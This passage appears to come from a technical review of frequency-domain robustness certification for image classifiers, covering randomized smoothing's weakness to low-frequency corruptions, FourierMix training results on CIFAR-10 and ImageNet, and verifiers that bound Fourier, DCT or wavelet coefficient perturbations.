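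All three classifiers had average certified radii below 0.3 at low to middle frequencies and much larger ones at high frequencies. They were trained to handle noise in different ways: one on noisy images, another with adversarial training added, and the third to maximise the certified radius.

The average certified radius falls both when predictions are wrong and when their radii are small, so a value of 0.25 could mean that every prediction is right with a radius of 0.25, or that half are right with a radius of 0.5. Still, simulated weather and lighting changes gave the same pattern. At the highest severity, the average radius fell by more than half on corruptions such as fog, frost and reduced contrast, while noise and JPEG compression did much less harm. Sun and colleagues note that classifiers trained for robustness without certificates stayed accurate on these images, so the images were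 still recognisable.

None of this contradicts the certificates. A wave of norm 4 in each of three channels has a total norm of 6.9, whereas no certified radius in these tests can exceed about 0.95, so the altered image is far outside the region that the clean image's certificate covers. The altered image has its own, equally valid certificate, but this guarantees only that the label stays the same for nearby images, even if that label is wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a classifier that gives every image the same label would certify all of them.

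The smoothing noise probably causes much of the weakness. Like the Gaussian noise that Yin and colleagues used in training, it hides fine detail, so the classifier relies on broad shading.

Sun and colleagues propose FourierMix as a remedy. It multiplies the amplitude of each Fourier coefficient of a training image by a random factor and adds a random shift to its phase. Because the amplitudes are scaled, low frequencies change as much as high ones relative to their strength in the image. FourierMix then blends the result with the original and with rotated or otherwise distorted copies. A consistency penalty discourages the network from giving different predictions for these versions or for noisy copies of them. The table shows the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 for corruptions grouped by frequency.

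| Training | Clean | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.435 |
| Gaussian noise, consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.346 | 0.451 | 0.520 |
| FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.326 | 0.386 | 0.453 |
| FourierMix, consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.384 | 0.473 | 0.521 |

Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, which does not need Fourier augmentation. FourierMix adds most at low frequencies, where it raises the certified radius from 0.346 to 0.384. On ImageNet, the low-frequency radius is 0.155 with Gaussian noise alone, 0.220 with a penalty and 0.239 with both FourierMix and a penalty. Combining the two reduces the weakness at low frequencies, but a clear gap between low and high frequencies remains.

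### Verifying a set of coefficients directly

Smoothing always certifies a ball. Programs called verifiers can certify other sets of perturbations, such as changes to ten chosen Fourier coefficients, by calculating bounds on a network's scores over the whole set. Most verifiers take a range of values for each pixel as input. *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio, 2025) places an inverse Fourier transform in front of the network, so that the verifier can take a range for each coefficient instead.

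The inverse transform is linear, so it is an ordinary network layer with fixed weights. If the network's first layer has weights W, the extended network computes

$$W(x+T^{\top}z)=Wx+(WT^{\top})z$$

where x is the fixed image and z holds the coefficient changes. The verifier treats z as the input. For the complex Fourier transform, z lists real and imaginary parts separately. The same construction works for the DCT and for wavelets.

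Translating the coefficient ranges into pixel ranges would be simpler but much less precise. Suppose that, in a row of four pixels, the constant DCT coefficient and the slowest non-constant one can each change by up to 0.1. The first pixel can then change by 0.115 and the second by 0.077. If a score is the first pixel minus the second, a verifier that treats the pixels as independent must allow for a change of 0.192. The score can actually change by only 0.038, because the constant coefficient moves both pixels equally and cancels out. Plain interval bound propagation through separate layers gives the looser bound, while a verifier that tracks linear relations, or merges the two layers as in the formula, gives the exact one.

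Hanspal and colleagues encode perturbations ranging from slow changes in brightness to white noise. Existing verifiers could prove useful guarantees against some of them, and training with these bounds raised verified robustness by up to 50%.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) had already presented an exact verifier that accepts any union of polytopes (shapes with flat sides) as the set of allowed perturbations. A limit on the largest DCT or Haar coefficient gives a rotated cube, which the verifier can handle directly. A limit on the magnitude of a Fourier coefficient gives a disc, so the verifier needs a polygon around it. A square is the simplest choice, but its corners allow magnitudes 41% above the limit. The main obstacle was network size. According to Cohen and colleagues, by 2019 nobody had made exact methods work on networks with more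 than about 100,000 activations.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 verify robustness to coordinated changes to many pixels without setting limits on coefficients. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) covers changes from systematic transformations and filters. The method in its 2025 draft verified 78% of 5,508 problems involving images, sound and health data. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, a 2026 conference paper, combines convolutions with independent pixel noise. A convolution with wrap-around edges multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a gain, so a range of blurring kernels also defines a set of Fourier perturbations, though a more restricted set than independent limits on each coefficient would allow.

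Some physical effects cannot be expressed as a linear layer. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, considers blur that depends on the target's position and intensity and on a property of the camera. The exact formula contains operations that verifiers do not support, so the researchers trained a small network to approximate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The proof therefore applies to the approximated blur, whose error they consider negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Inverse Fourier, cosine and wavelet transforms are linear and need no such approximation, but there appear to be no published certificates for limits on wavelet coefficients.
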